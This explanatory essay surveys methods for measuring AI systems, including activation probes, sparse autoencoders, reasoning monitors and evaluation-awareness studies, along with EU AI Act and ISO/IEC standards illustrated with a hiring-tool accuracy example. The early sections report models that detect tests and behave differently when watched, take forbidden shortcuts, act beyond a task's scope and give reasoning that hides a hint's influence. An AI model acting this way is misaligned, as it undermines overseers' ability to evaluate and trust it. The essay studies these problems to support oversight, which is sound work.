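A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one concept in a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used one to find out whether six open models distinguish tests from real use. They started with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair, the researchers took the activations at the last token and subtracted the evaluator's list of numbers from the user's. The average of the 16 differences is a direction *v*, and a new prompt with activations *a* gets the score

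*s* = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|.

A higher score means the activations more closely resemble those for a real user. The researchers scored 100 real prompts from WildChat and 100 from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In every model, at least one layer separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen case from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

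This result is modest and may overstate the probe's performance. The figure is for the best layer, and some layers did worse than guessing. Real chats also differ from benchmark questions in tone and subject, so a probe could separate them without detecting anything about testing. A control with random directions suggests that the probe's direction carries real information, but it doesn't show what that information is.

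A standard would need a probe's error rates, and *AgentDecept* (2026) reports some. Its probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold where 2% of harmless turns triggered an alarm, it caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. False alarms also add up over a long run. If an agent takes 20 turns and the alarms are independent, about a third of honest runs will set off at least one at the 2% threshold. If one run in 100 involved falsification, only about one flagged run in 60 would be a real case.

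The probe read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as that model processed transcripts of runs by Google's Gemini. This is a practical way to screen the conduct of a closed model, but it measures how GLM represents that conduct and gives no direct evidence of Gemini's internal state.

It is also unclear which concept a probe detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. A model in such a role makes false statements without trying to deceive anyone. Developers had trained one of these probes on simple true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations. The paper notes that some probes whose descriptions mention "deception" had in effect learned to detect lies, and that probes can learn other concepts that happen to recur in their training data.

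*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of prompt used to train a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in its performance. Two laboratories that followed the same procedure with different wording could therefore produce quite different detectors, so a test-method standard would have to specify the wording. A single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032. Matching a probe to each kind raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe for that kind.

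The most optimistic recent work is *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model never puts into words. Its training data cover 28 families of examples, and the researchers estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. They checked the labels against the judgement of another model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate excludes any mistakes that Fable 5 shares with the labels. They also test their probes on models deliberately trained to have hidden goals, which is closer to ground truth because whoever trains such a model knows the right answer. It is still unknown whether a planted goal looks the same in the activations as one that arises by accident, and I doubt that any standard could assume it does.

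### Decomposing activations into features

A probe finds only the concept it was built for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list all the concepts a model uses. They rest on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, so that each concept corresponds to a direction across many numbers. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions *d*ⱼ and rewrites each list of activations *x* as

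*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … ,

where nearly all the *z*ⱼ are zero. Training rewards it for reproducing *x* accurately with few active directions. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction, which they call a feature, and give it a name such as "legal terminology".

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the features are the right ones by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, four leading designs each reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. They found the common directions but missed almost all the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work because a concept linked to a rare failure may itself be rare.

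Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose important parts they had fixed at random values or kept close to random.

| Score | Trained autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
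| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is slightly less damning than it looks, because one of the partly random versions let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves room to learn something useful. The result also casts more doubt on the scores than on the features, which may be better than the scores can show. This is still a serious problem for a standard, because an inspector would have only the scores.

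Repeatability is another weakness. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier findings that the features depend heavily on the random starting values, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can work well without its features being reproducible. Two inspectors could examine the same model and list different concepts, and the method has no known error rate on real models.

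### Reading a model's written reasoning

Researchers can read a model's written reasoning directly and test how much it reveals about what the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes one such test. Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its reasoning and answers a question about what Astra did. The researchers then check the monitor's answer against a grader's labels. In some tasks, they plant a hint and check whether it changes Astra's answers. When it does, they can see whether the monitor finds any trace of the hint's influence in the reasoning.

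OpenAI summarises the results by multiplying the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72. By this measure, Astra's reasoning was less informative than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. In a few kinds of task, the gap remained even when the reasoning was equally long. On some health questions, for example, the hint shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

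This approach has the best ground truth of the three, but only for situations that researchers construct. Some labels are also doubtful. When OpenAI reviewed one set of apparent errors by hand, most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. Small samples add uncertainty. OpenAI reports results for some tasks with as few as three real cases, and a monitor that caught all three could still have a true detection rate of only 37%.

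The error rate also changes from one model to the next. OpenAI measures how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Inspectors can rely less on this text as a faithful record as models become more able to shape it. A laboratory that had validated the method on GPT-5.5 would have had to validate it again within two releases.

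Probes and written reasoning can also give different results. Heidari and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check 3,000 outputs from each of their six models for signs that the model had recognised a test. It found none in at least 93.9% of them. Across prompts, the correlation between its scores and the probe's was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and for four of the six models a random direction matched GPT-5.4's scores at least as well as the probe did. Yet when they shifted the activations along the probe's direction, the models mentioned being tested more often. The direction therefore affects what models write, but it is a poor guide to what they will write about a given prompt. Without ground truth for what a model has recognised, nobody can tell which of the two measurements is wrong.

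### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, the ability that Heidari and colleagues were looking for, is a particular problem for standards because product standards assume that an item behaves in the laboratory as it does elsewhere. That assumption is safe for a bicycle helmet, which cannot detect that it is being tested. It was not safe for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

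*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project by the research programme LASR Labs and AISI, measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

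These figures depend heavily on method. Using the same questions for every model, rather than choosing the best ones for each, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Which model produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores and could change the ranking. The origin of each transcript is known, but Li and colleagues point out that awareness has no well-defined ground truth. A model that answers correctly when asked may never raise the question while working on a task. It may also answer dishonestly, and nobody has yet tested for this.

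Developers and outside evaluators now publish their own figures. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes evaluation awareness as significant and not always put into words. The company used interpretability tools to look for this awareness in the internals of a later model, Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the result. The OpenAI system card includes figures from both OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

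| Evaluator and method | Model | Share showing awareness | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, written reasoning in simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Apollo Research, written reasoning in six test environments | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic, internal signs linked to a choice the model made | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 35% (Mythos 5.1) |

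All three figures rose from the earlier model, but they can't be compared with each other. Astra's rate was four times as high in Apollo's tests as in OpenAI's, and reached 50.6% when Apollo let the model reason for longer. Part of the difference presumably comes from the realism of OpenAI's simulation, which OpenAI built from real coding sessions.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. The second possibility arose when AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra took harmful actions outside the scope of its task, and its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. AISI could not yet tell how much this had influenced the model, so it could not say how likely Astra would be to act the same way in a real network. Apollo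 concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that, for this reason, declined to give any assessment of a leading model.

The evidence conflicts on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, which is what matters for a standard. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when a reasoning model states that it is being tested, this has little effect on its behaviour. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the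 share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, findings about one model may not apply to its successor.

OpenAI tried a simpler check on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It excluded every simulated coding task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can't rule out awareness that a model doesn't write down. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

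### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 asks for

The international committee for AI standards has published only one document on this subject, the technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, September 2025). It defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It describes explainability methods, sorts them by properties such as audience and depth, and advises which suit a developer, an auditor or a regulator at each stage of a system's life. It presents these methods as a way to comply with legal requirements for explainability.

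Its scope covers description and guidance, but not a test that an explanation must pass. The March 2025 draft names the property such a test would measure, "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the outcomes an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. The published text has a short clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. It also has an annex on concerns and limitations, which in the draft covers over-interpretation and explanations that are too persuasive.

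However, a provider could meet the draft's definition of an explanation and still be wrong about what caused a decision. An explanation may express either a "rationale", which identifies what actually affected the decision, or a "justification", which is information sufficient to reach the decision whether or not the system used it. Astra's reasoning on the health questions could count as an explanation of the second kind, although it made a seemingly independent case for an answer that a hint had shifted.

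### Standard evidence or research tool

Internal measures could plausibly become standard evidence soon. Anthropic already cites interpretability findings in its alignment assessments, and OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring because models' written reasoning has become less informative. Li and colleagues want developers to report evaluation-awareness scores alongside every safety evaluation, and have released a tool that needs only ordinary access to a model. Standards bodies could ask for these scores without setting a threshold.

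An AI system's internal state arguably cannot yet be measured, because none of these methods has an error rate that carries over to a new model. Keller and colleagues list it as an open question how and when reasoning and hidden activations give more reliable measurements than outputs alone. Independent laboratories also cannot reproduce results that require access only the developer has.

Comparisons like peralice's may be the nearest thing to a usable test method, because they don't require anyone to establish what a model has recognised. A laboratory runs the same task with and without a cue that it is a test, and reports the difference in behaviour with a margin of error. The weakness is that it is hard to convince a model that it isn't being tested. Internal methods could help. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently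 when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. They knew how the model behaved with real users because they had trained that behaviour into it, but an inspector with a new commercial model would not know this. Adjusting activations can also damage a model's output. Heidari and colleagues found that strong adjustments made one of their models return empty answers.

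## What do the European AI Act standards require where no accepted measure exists?

Where there is no agreed way to measure a property, a standards committee can still require each provider to choose a measure, set a limit and write down the reasons. The European standards for the AI Act mostly do this. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring as a key example of high-risk AI. Suppose a company wants to sell applicant-screening software in the EU and needs to know how accurate it has to be.

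Article 15(1) of the Act requires the tool to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life, but the Act prescribes neither a figure nor a metric. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers normally use "accuracy" for the share of predictions that are correct. The Commission's request to the standards bodies defines it more broadly, as a system's capability to perform its intended task, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. The company must also list its metrics in the technical documentation, justify them, and report the accuracy it expects both overall and for particular groups of people.

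### Limits that the provider sets: EN 18286

The committee has finished only one of the main standards for the Act, EN 18286, on quality management. It sent out a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), for comment in October 2025. Clause 8.4.1 of the draft requires the provider to write test plans that suit the system's purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The tests must be reproducible and follow best practice, and the plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The draft supplies neither the limits nor a test method. If the American helmet rule worked this way, each manufacturer would choose its own drop height and maximum acceleration, and an inspector would check that it had recorded them.

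The draft separates verification from validation. To verify the hiring tool, the company checks that it meets its specification, for instance that it classifies 90% of test applicants correctly. To validate it, the company checks that the specification is adequate for the purpose, in this case by deciding whether 90% is good enough for hiring. Validation is harder, but its clause is looser. The verification clause requires verifiable measures, while the validation clause allows "other suitable measures" and lets the provider decide how often to repeat validation.

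These clauses still have some force. The provider has to turn its legal duties into complete, unambiguous and testable system requirements, and review them before sale. An auditor could fault a company for running tests without first deciding what result would count as a pass, but would have little basis for objecting to a low limit that the company had documented well. After launch, the provider also defines what counts as a breach, including how far the system may exceed a threshold before anyone has to act.

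The drafters took their definition of "quality" from ISO 9000, the general standard for quality management terms, but removed the idea of degree. In the draft, quality means a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, so a system either has it or lacks it. That suits a legal test, but it makes the limit matter even more, because the result depends entirely on where the provider set it.

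Workers could help to draw it. The draft describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" for anyone developing recruitment software, because they know which effects to investigate. But this is only an example attached to a recommendation that the provider "should consider" consultation, so a company that consulted nobody could still conform.

The vote on the final text closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), reproduces the published standard's scope in its catalogue, and it differs slightly from the draft's. The published scope no longer mentions improving the management system, adds that the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, and describes the standard as "not specific to any particular sector". None of these changes sets a limit. Committees can also reword clauses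 between enquiry and publication, so the October 2025 text shows the drafters' approach but may not match the exact wording that auditors now apply.

Providers that follow EN 18286 gain a presumption of conformity only because the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, a step it announced in October 2026. Under the draft, that presumption would not extend to accuracy, because an annex matches the standard's clauses to the Act's articles on quality management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, but not to Article 15, which covers accuracy. The company could therefore have an excellent management system and still have to prove some other way that its hiring tool is accurate enough.

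### Acceptable risk in prEN 18228

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, where the company might hope to find its limit, is still a draft. National bodies began a 12-week ballot on it on 7 May 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards body. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists a public comment period in Germany from 11 September to 11 November.

The May 2026 text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), treats risk as having two components, the probability of harm and its severity. The provider has to identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, reduce it, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For that last step it must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026)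 describes an earlier version as setting out methods for judging whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. The company thus gets procedures for writing a limit and for comparing its tool with that limit.

The draft has separate processes for individual risks and for the overall risk that remains, an annex section on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and a one-page annex on objective evidence for setting criteria. These procedural provisions could stop a company from simply declaring its tool acceptable.

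Both components of risk are hard to quantify for a hiring tool, though. The company can measure the probability of a wrongful rejection if it knows which applicants deserved to pass. Measuring the probability of a rare failure, such as one that affects only applicants with an unusual disability, may require far more test cases than the company has. Severity is even harder to quantify. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of severity from prEN 18228 and includes a note that the definition does not imply a numerical measure. For harm to fundamental rights, the provider considers factors such as how many people the harm affects, whether it is reversible and whether the victims are under 18. Two companies could apply these factors to identical tools and reach different limits, and both would have complete files.

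The provider must also take account of "the generally acknowledged state of the art". In a mature field, a company that ignored the usual test would therefore have to explain why. The requirement gives less guidance where specialists disagree about which test to use.

### The search for the accuracy standard

A test method would most obviously belong in the standard on accuracy. The draft of EN 18286 refers providers to prEN 18229-2 for more on testing accuracy. This matches older records, including the ISS listing, which describes prEN 18229-2 as covering accuracy and robustness and gives a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. But in a July list from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), prEN 18229-2 covers transparency, prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight, and no part covers accuracy or robustness.

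Accuracy and robustness have since reappeared as separate projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists accuracy as Part 4 (planned as EN 18229-4) and robustness as Part 5 (planned as EN 18229-5), both with a starting date of 4 August 2026. DIN lists no draft of either. The split matches the Commission's original request, in which accuracy and robustness are items 6 and 7, according to *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports work on standards.

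Other documents are still out of date. Another DIN entry still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below it is about transparency. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervision agency for the period before harmonised standards exist, also uses the old number. A company that ordered prEN 18229-2 to learn how to test its hiring tool might receive a document on transparency. The draft of EN 18286 has other errors, including a clause that gives the number of the risk management standard as prEN 18288, which is a taxonomy of computer vision tasks.

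The committee has 35 standards under development, according to Portail Qualité. Those most relevant to the Act stand as follows.

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Ballot from 7 May 2026 | ISS |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 | DIN |
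| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry closed 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Accuracy | Project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed | DIN |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | Project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed | DIN |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| prEN 18283, 18284 and 18285 | Bias, datasets and conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
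| prEN 18281 and ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating computer vision and language systems | Under development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

The standards for accuracy and robustness depend more on measurement than those for logging or human oversight, and they are the furthest behind. The delay may be partly administrative, since a project's timeline restarts when it gets a new number. The cybersecurity draft is further along. It covers attacks such as poisoning the training data, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as providing "objective criteria". The risk management draft uses the same phrase for criteria that the provider has to write, so the phrase does not guarantee that a standard sets a number.

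Only the accuracy standard's short scope is public. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and will not be specific to any sector.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes a further difficulty that a robustness standard will face. Testers have to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances it should withstand, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. For the hiring tool, the company might want the same people to pass when they change the layout of their CVs, misspell a word or use an unfamiliar job title. A tool could cope with the first two changes and fail on the third. The right tests depend on the use, the data and the model, so a general requirement to "test robustness" leaves most of what to test unspecified.

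### Two hiring tools and four choices

Even with a finished accuracy standard, the company would face decisions that statistics alone cannot settle. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result to accept. Each is partly a technical decision and partly a judgement about which harms matter most. The paper works through them for software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but they also arise in hiring.

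In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 are qualified. Tool A rejects 10 qualified applicants and passes 90 unqualified ones. Tool B rejects 30 qualified applicants and passes 20 unqualified ones.

| Metric | What it measures | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | 90% | 95% |
| Recall | Share of qualified applicants who pass | 90% | 70% |
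| Precision | Share of passing applicants who are qualified | 50% | 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the success rates on qualified and unqualified applicants | 90% | 84% |
| F1 score | Precision and recall combined, with equal weight | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Tool B is more accurate, but it rejects three times as many qualified people. Accuracy also makes any tool look better than it is when one outcome is rare. A program that rejected every applicant would be right 900 times out of 1,000, the same as Tool A. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with a real example, a skin cancer app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by never detecting it.

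To choose a metric, the company has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. One technique in the paper multiplies one type of error by a factor *U*. If rejecting a qualified person counts *U* times as much as passing an unqualified one, Tool A's weighted errors total 10*U* + 90 and Tool B's total 30*U* + 20. The totals are equal when *U* is 3.5, and Tool A is better at any higher value. A wrongly rejected applicant may lose a job, while an unqualified one who passes may take up half an hour of a recruiter's time, so a factor well above 3.5 seems easy to defend. The employer buying the tool may prefer a lower factor, because it pays for the interviews and rarely learns whom it missed. Some people would object to any such weighting, and the paper acknowledges that using one is already an ethical assumption.

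The company could report several metrics, but it then has to balance them. A common way is the F-score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*F* = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*).

A higher *β* gives more weight to recall. At *β* = 1, Tool B scores 0.74 and Tool A scores 0.64. At *β* = 2, Tool A scores 0.78 and Tool B scores 0.71. The tools tie at *β* = 1.5, whereas in the previous calculation they tied at a factor of 3.5. An auditor who saw only "F-score, *β* = 1.5" would struggle to tell what the company had assumed about the harm to applicants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately. The Act explicitly requires separate accuracy figures for specific groups of people, but not for each kind of error.

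The result also depends on the test data. Suppose the company tests the tools on 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants. If each tool's accuracy within each group stays the same, Tool A still scores 90%, but Tool B falls from 95% to 84%. Tool A is more accurate whenever more than 28% of applicants are qualified. If a company sells to employers with very different applicant pools, no single accuracy figure will apply to all of them.

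An average can also hide poor results for one group. If 20 of the 100 qualified applicants are over 55, Tool B could reject 12 of them and 18 of the other 80. Its accuracy would still be 95% and its recall 70%, but it would pass only 40% of the qualified older people, compared with about 78% of the other qualified applicants. With only 20 people in the group, that 40% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Testers can build a test set with the right proportions of each group, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult as the number of characteristics grows. A set with the right shares of women and older people may still contain very few older women.

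The example also assumes that someone knows who is qualified. A biopsy can usually settle whether a mole is malignant, but a hiring tool's records often show only whom earlier recruiters chose, and nobody finds out how the people they rejected would have done. If those recruiters undervalued a group, a tool that copied their choices would score well. This is a problem of construct validity, which can't be fixed by changing the metric or the sample size.

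Finally, the company needs a threshold. If it requires 90% accuracy, both tools pass, and so does the program that rejects everyone. If it requires 80% recall, only Tool A passes. If it requires 70% precision, only Tool B passes, and neither tool meets both the recall and precision requirements. Comparing the tools with human recruiters may help, but the company must then choose between average recruiters and the best ones. Recruiters can also tolerate more mistakes from a tool that only sets the order in which they read applications than from one that rejects people they never see.

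The company also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Tool B's 70% recall comes from 100 qualified applicants, so its margin of error is about nine points. If the limit were 65%, the tool would pass under a rule that uses the estimate but fail under one that uses the lower end of the range, about 61%. The draft of EN 18286 would let the company write either rule into its test plan.

Providers usually assess their own conformity, so the first outsider to question these decisions may be a market surveillance authority, after the tool is on sale. The authority can impose fines of up to €15 million, but it may have limited access to the system and few staff who can reconstruct the company's reasoning. In an April 2026 paper, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predicted that harmonised standards would support procedural compliance and leave the main choices to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement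 agencies. Accuracy became a separate project after the paper appeared, and the drafts since then are consistent with its forecast.

### Can sector standards supply the limits?

The drafters have good reasons for their position. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes the trustworthiness framework as a set of general requirements and a method for adapting them to specific domains and applications. No committee could write one accuracy limit for hiring tools, tumour detectors and power station safety systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues agree that uniform thresholds cannot work. They also note that scientists have not settled on acceptable error rates in many domains, and that European standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions. An unelected committee of engineers and company representatives is arguably the wrong group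 to decide how many qualified people an employer may wrongly reject.

This defence works only if someone else supplies the limits. Bisconti and Galisai assign this task to sector standards, but there are few signs that these will supply limits soon. Medical devices, a long-regulated sector, are among the best served and have more detailed guidance than hiring. The EVS catalogue includes CEN ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, which gives guidance on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices. It explains how to apply ISO 14971, the sector's established risk management standard. But ISO 14971 does not set a numerical limit either, and leaves the manufacturer to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

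The prospects for hiring are less clear. Portail Qualité's list of the European AI committee's main documents includes planned guidance on risk management for critical digital infrastructure, but nothing specific to recruitment. The list is selective, and other committees may be working on the subject. The evaluation standards for language and computer vision systems are closer to completion than the accuracy standard, but they divide AI by type of task rather than by what is at stake. The same methods could apply to a CV screening tool and a junk mail filter because both classify text, even though wrongly rejecting a job applicant is more serious than wrongly blocking an advertisement.

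Article 15(2) of the Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. As of April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not tell whether anyone was developing such benchmarks or what form they would take.

The defence is also weaker for methods than for limits. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the Commission recognises in its request that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from, and the planned standards do not yet offer this for robustness. For accuracy, a general standard could require every provider of a classification tool to report the two kinds of error separately, with margins of error, to state how common each outcome was in the test data, and to compare the tool with the simplest possible program, such as one that rejects everyone. These requirements would suit a tumour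 detector as well as a hiring tool, and none involves deciding how much error is acceptable. They would fit best in Part 4. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that, before the committee split the accuracy and robustness standard, it already planned for that document to cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics.

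## How far do the international standards on robustness and functional safety reach?

The committee writing Europe's accuracy and robustness standards can draw on the work of SC 42, the international committee for AI standards. In July 2026, SC 42 had 48 documents in development besides those it had published, according to Portail Qualité. Few documents in either group help measure what an AI system does. Portail Qualité lists eleven published standards or series as the major ones, and most cover terminology, data, transparency or management. Only the 24029 series, which includes ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is about testing how a system behaves.

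### Published standards and drafts

Two other projects deal with measurement. ISO/IEC 4213, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, does not cover text generation. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), part of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, applies an existing family of software testing standards to AI. Under it, testers choose techniques according to the system's risks.

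| Document | Subject | Kind | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in an organisation | Management | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors who certify to 42001 | Management | Published July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Performance of classifiers | Measurement | Published October 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance on four kinds of task (will replace TS 4213) | Measurement | Draft dated July 2026, in enquiry |
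| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks, overview | Measurement | Published 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness, formal methods | Measurement | Published August 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness, statistical methods | Measurement | Draft, enquiry vote closed |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Testing AI systems, overview | Measurement | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Measurement | Second draft registered February 2026 |

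The management standards are finished, but much of the measurement work is still in draft. Members sent the first final draft of 42119-3 back to the committee in October 2025. SC 42 also plans parts of the 42119 series on red-teaming and on generative systems that respond to prompts. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) puts a standard for testing systems that keep learning after release at least five years away.

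### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so certifiers award its certificate to organisations rather than to AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the auditors, because they need specialised knowledge of subjects such as data quality and transparency.

If the company selling hiring software obtains a 42001 certificate, a customer can conclude that the company has a process for managing AI and that a qualified outsider has examined that process. But the certificate doesn't state how many qualified applicants the software rejects, or that anyone outside the company has tested the software.

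The company has to evaluate its tool, but it has a lot of freedom in how. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, explains that under 42001 and ISO's software quality standards an organisation can always define its own measures and targets. Comparing different companies' products is much harder, because two systems that do the same task may differ in their models, algorithms and training data. One scoring method that Trenta describes divides each measurement *M* by the best known value *B*, multiplies the result by a weight *w* and adds everything up. With two measurements, the score is

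*Q* = *w*₁*M*₁/*B*₁ + *w*₂*M*₂/*B*₂.

The choice of weights can change which of the two hypothetical hiring tools from the discussion of the European standards scores higher. Tool A has 90% accuracy and 90% recall, while Tool B has 95% accuracy and 70% recall. If the best known values are 95% for accuracy and 90% for recall, equal weights give Tool A a score of 0.97 and Tool B 0.89. A company that puts 90% of the weight on accuracy would get 0.95 for Tool A and 0.98 for Tool B.

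Trenta also compared three existing evaluation practices with the ISO approach and found all of them consistent with it. The first was HELM, an academic test of language models with 42 scenarios and 57 measures. The second was Papers with Code, a website that ranked models by their scores on a single dataset per task. If both of these conform, the ISO approach leaves most of the choice of test open. The third was a standard from the UN's telecommunications agency for testing AI processors. Trenta calls it the only standard that gives both a training scenario and a target value, for example 74.9% accuracy for a particular image classifier on a particular dataset. But the classifier is used to test the processor, so the target isn't a judgement about how accurate an AI system needs to be.

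Certifying a product would require testing the product itself. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, certifiers can use ISO/IEC 42006 as part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products. As of July 2026, SC 42 was still developing ISO/IEC 42007, which will give high-level guidance on designing such schemes. Someone would still have to supply the tests and thresholds for each scheme.

### Proving that a decision stays the same

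ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which can prove a property for every input in a region, whereas a test checks only the inputs that someone tries. A typical proof shows that a network's decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one.

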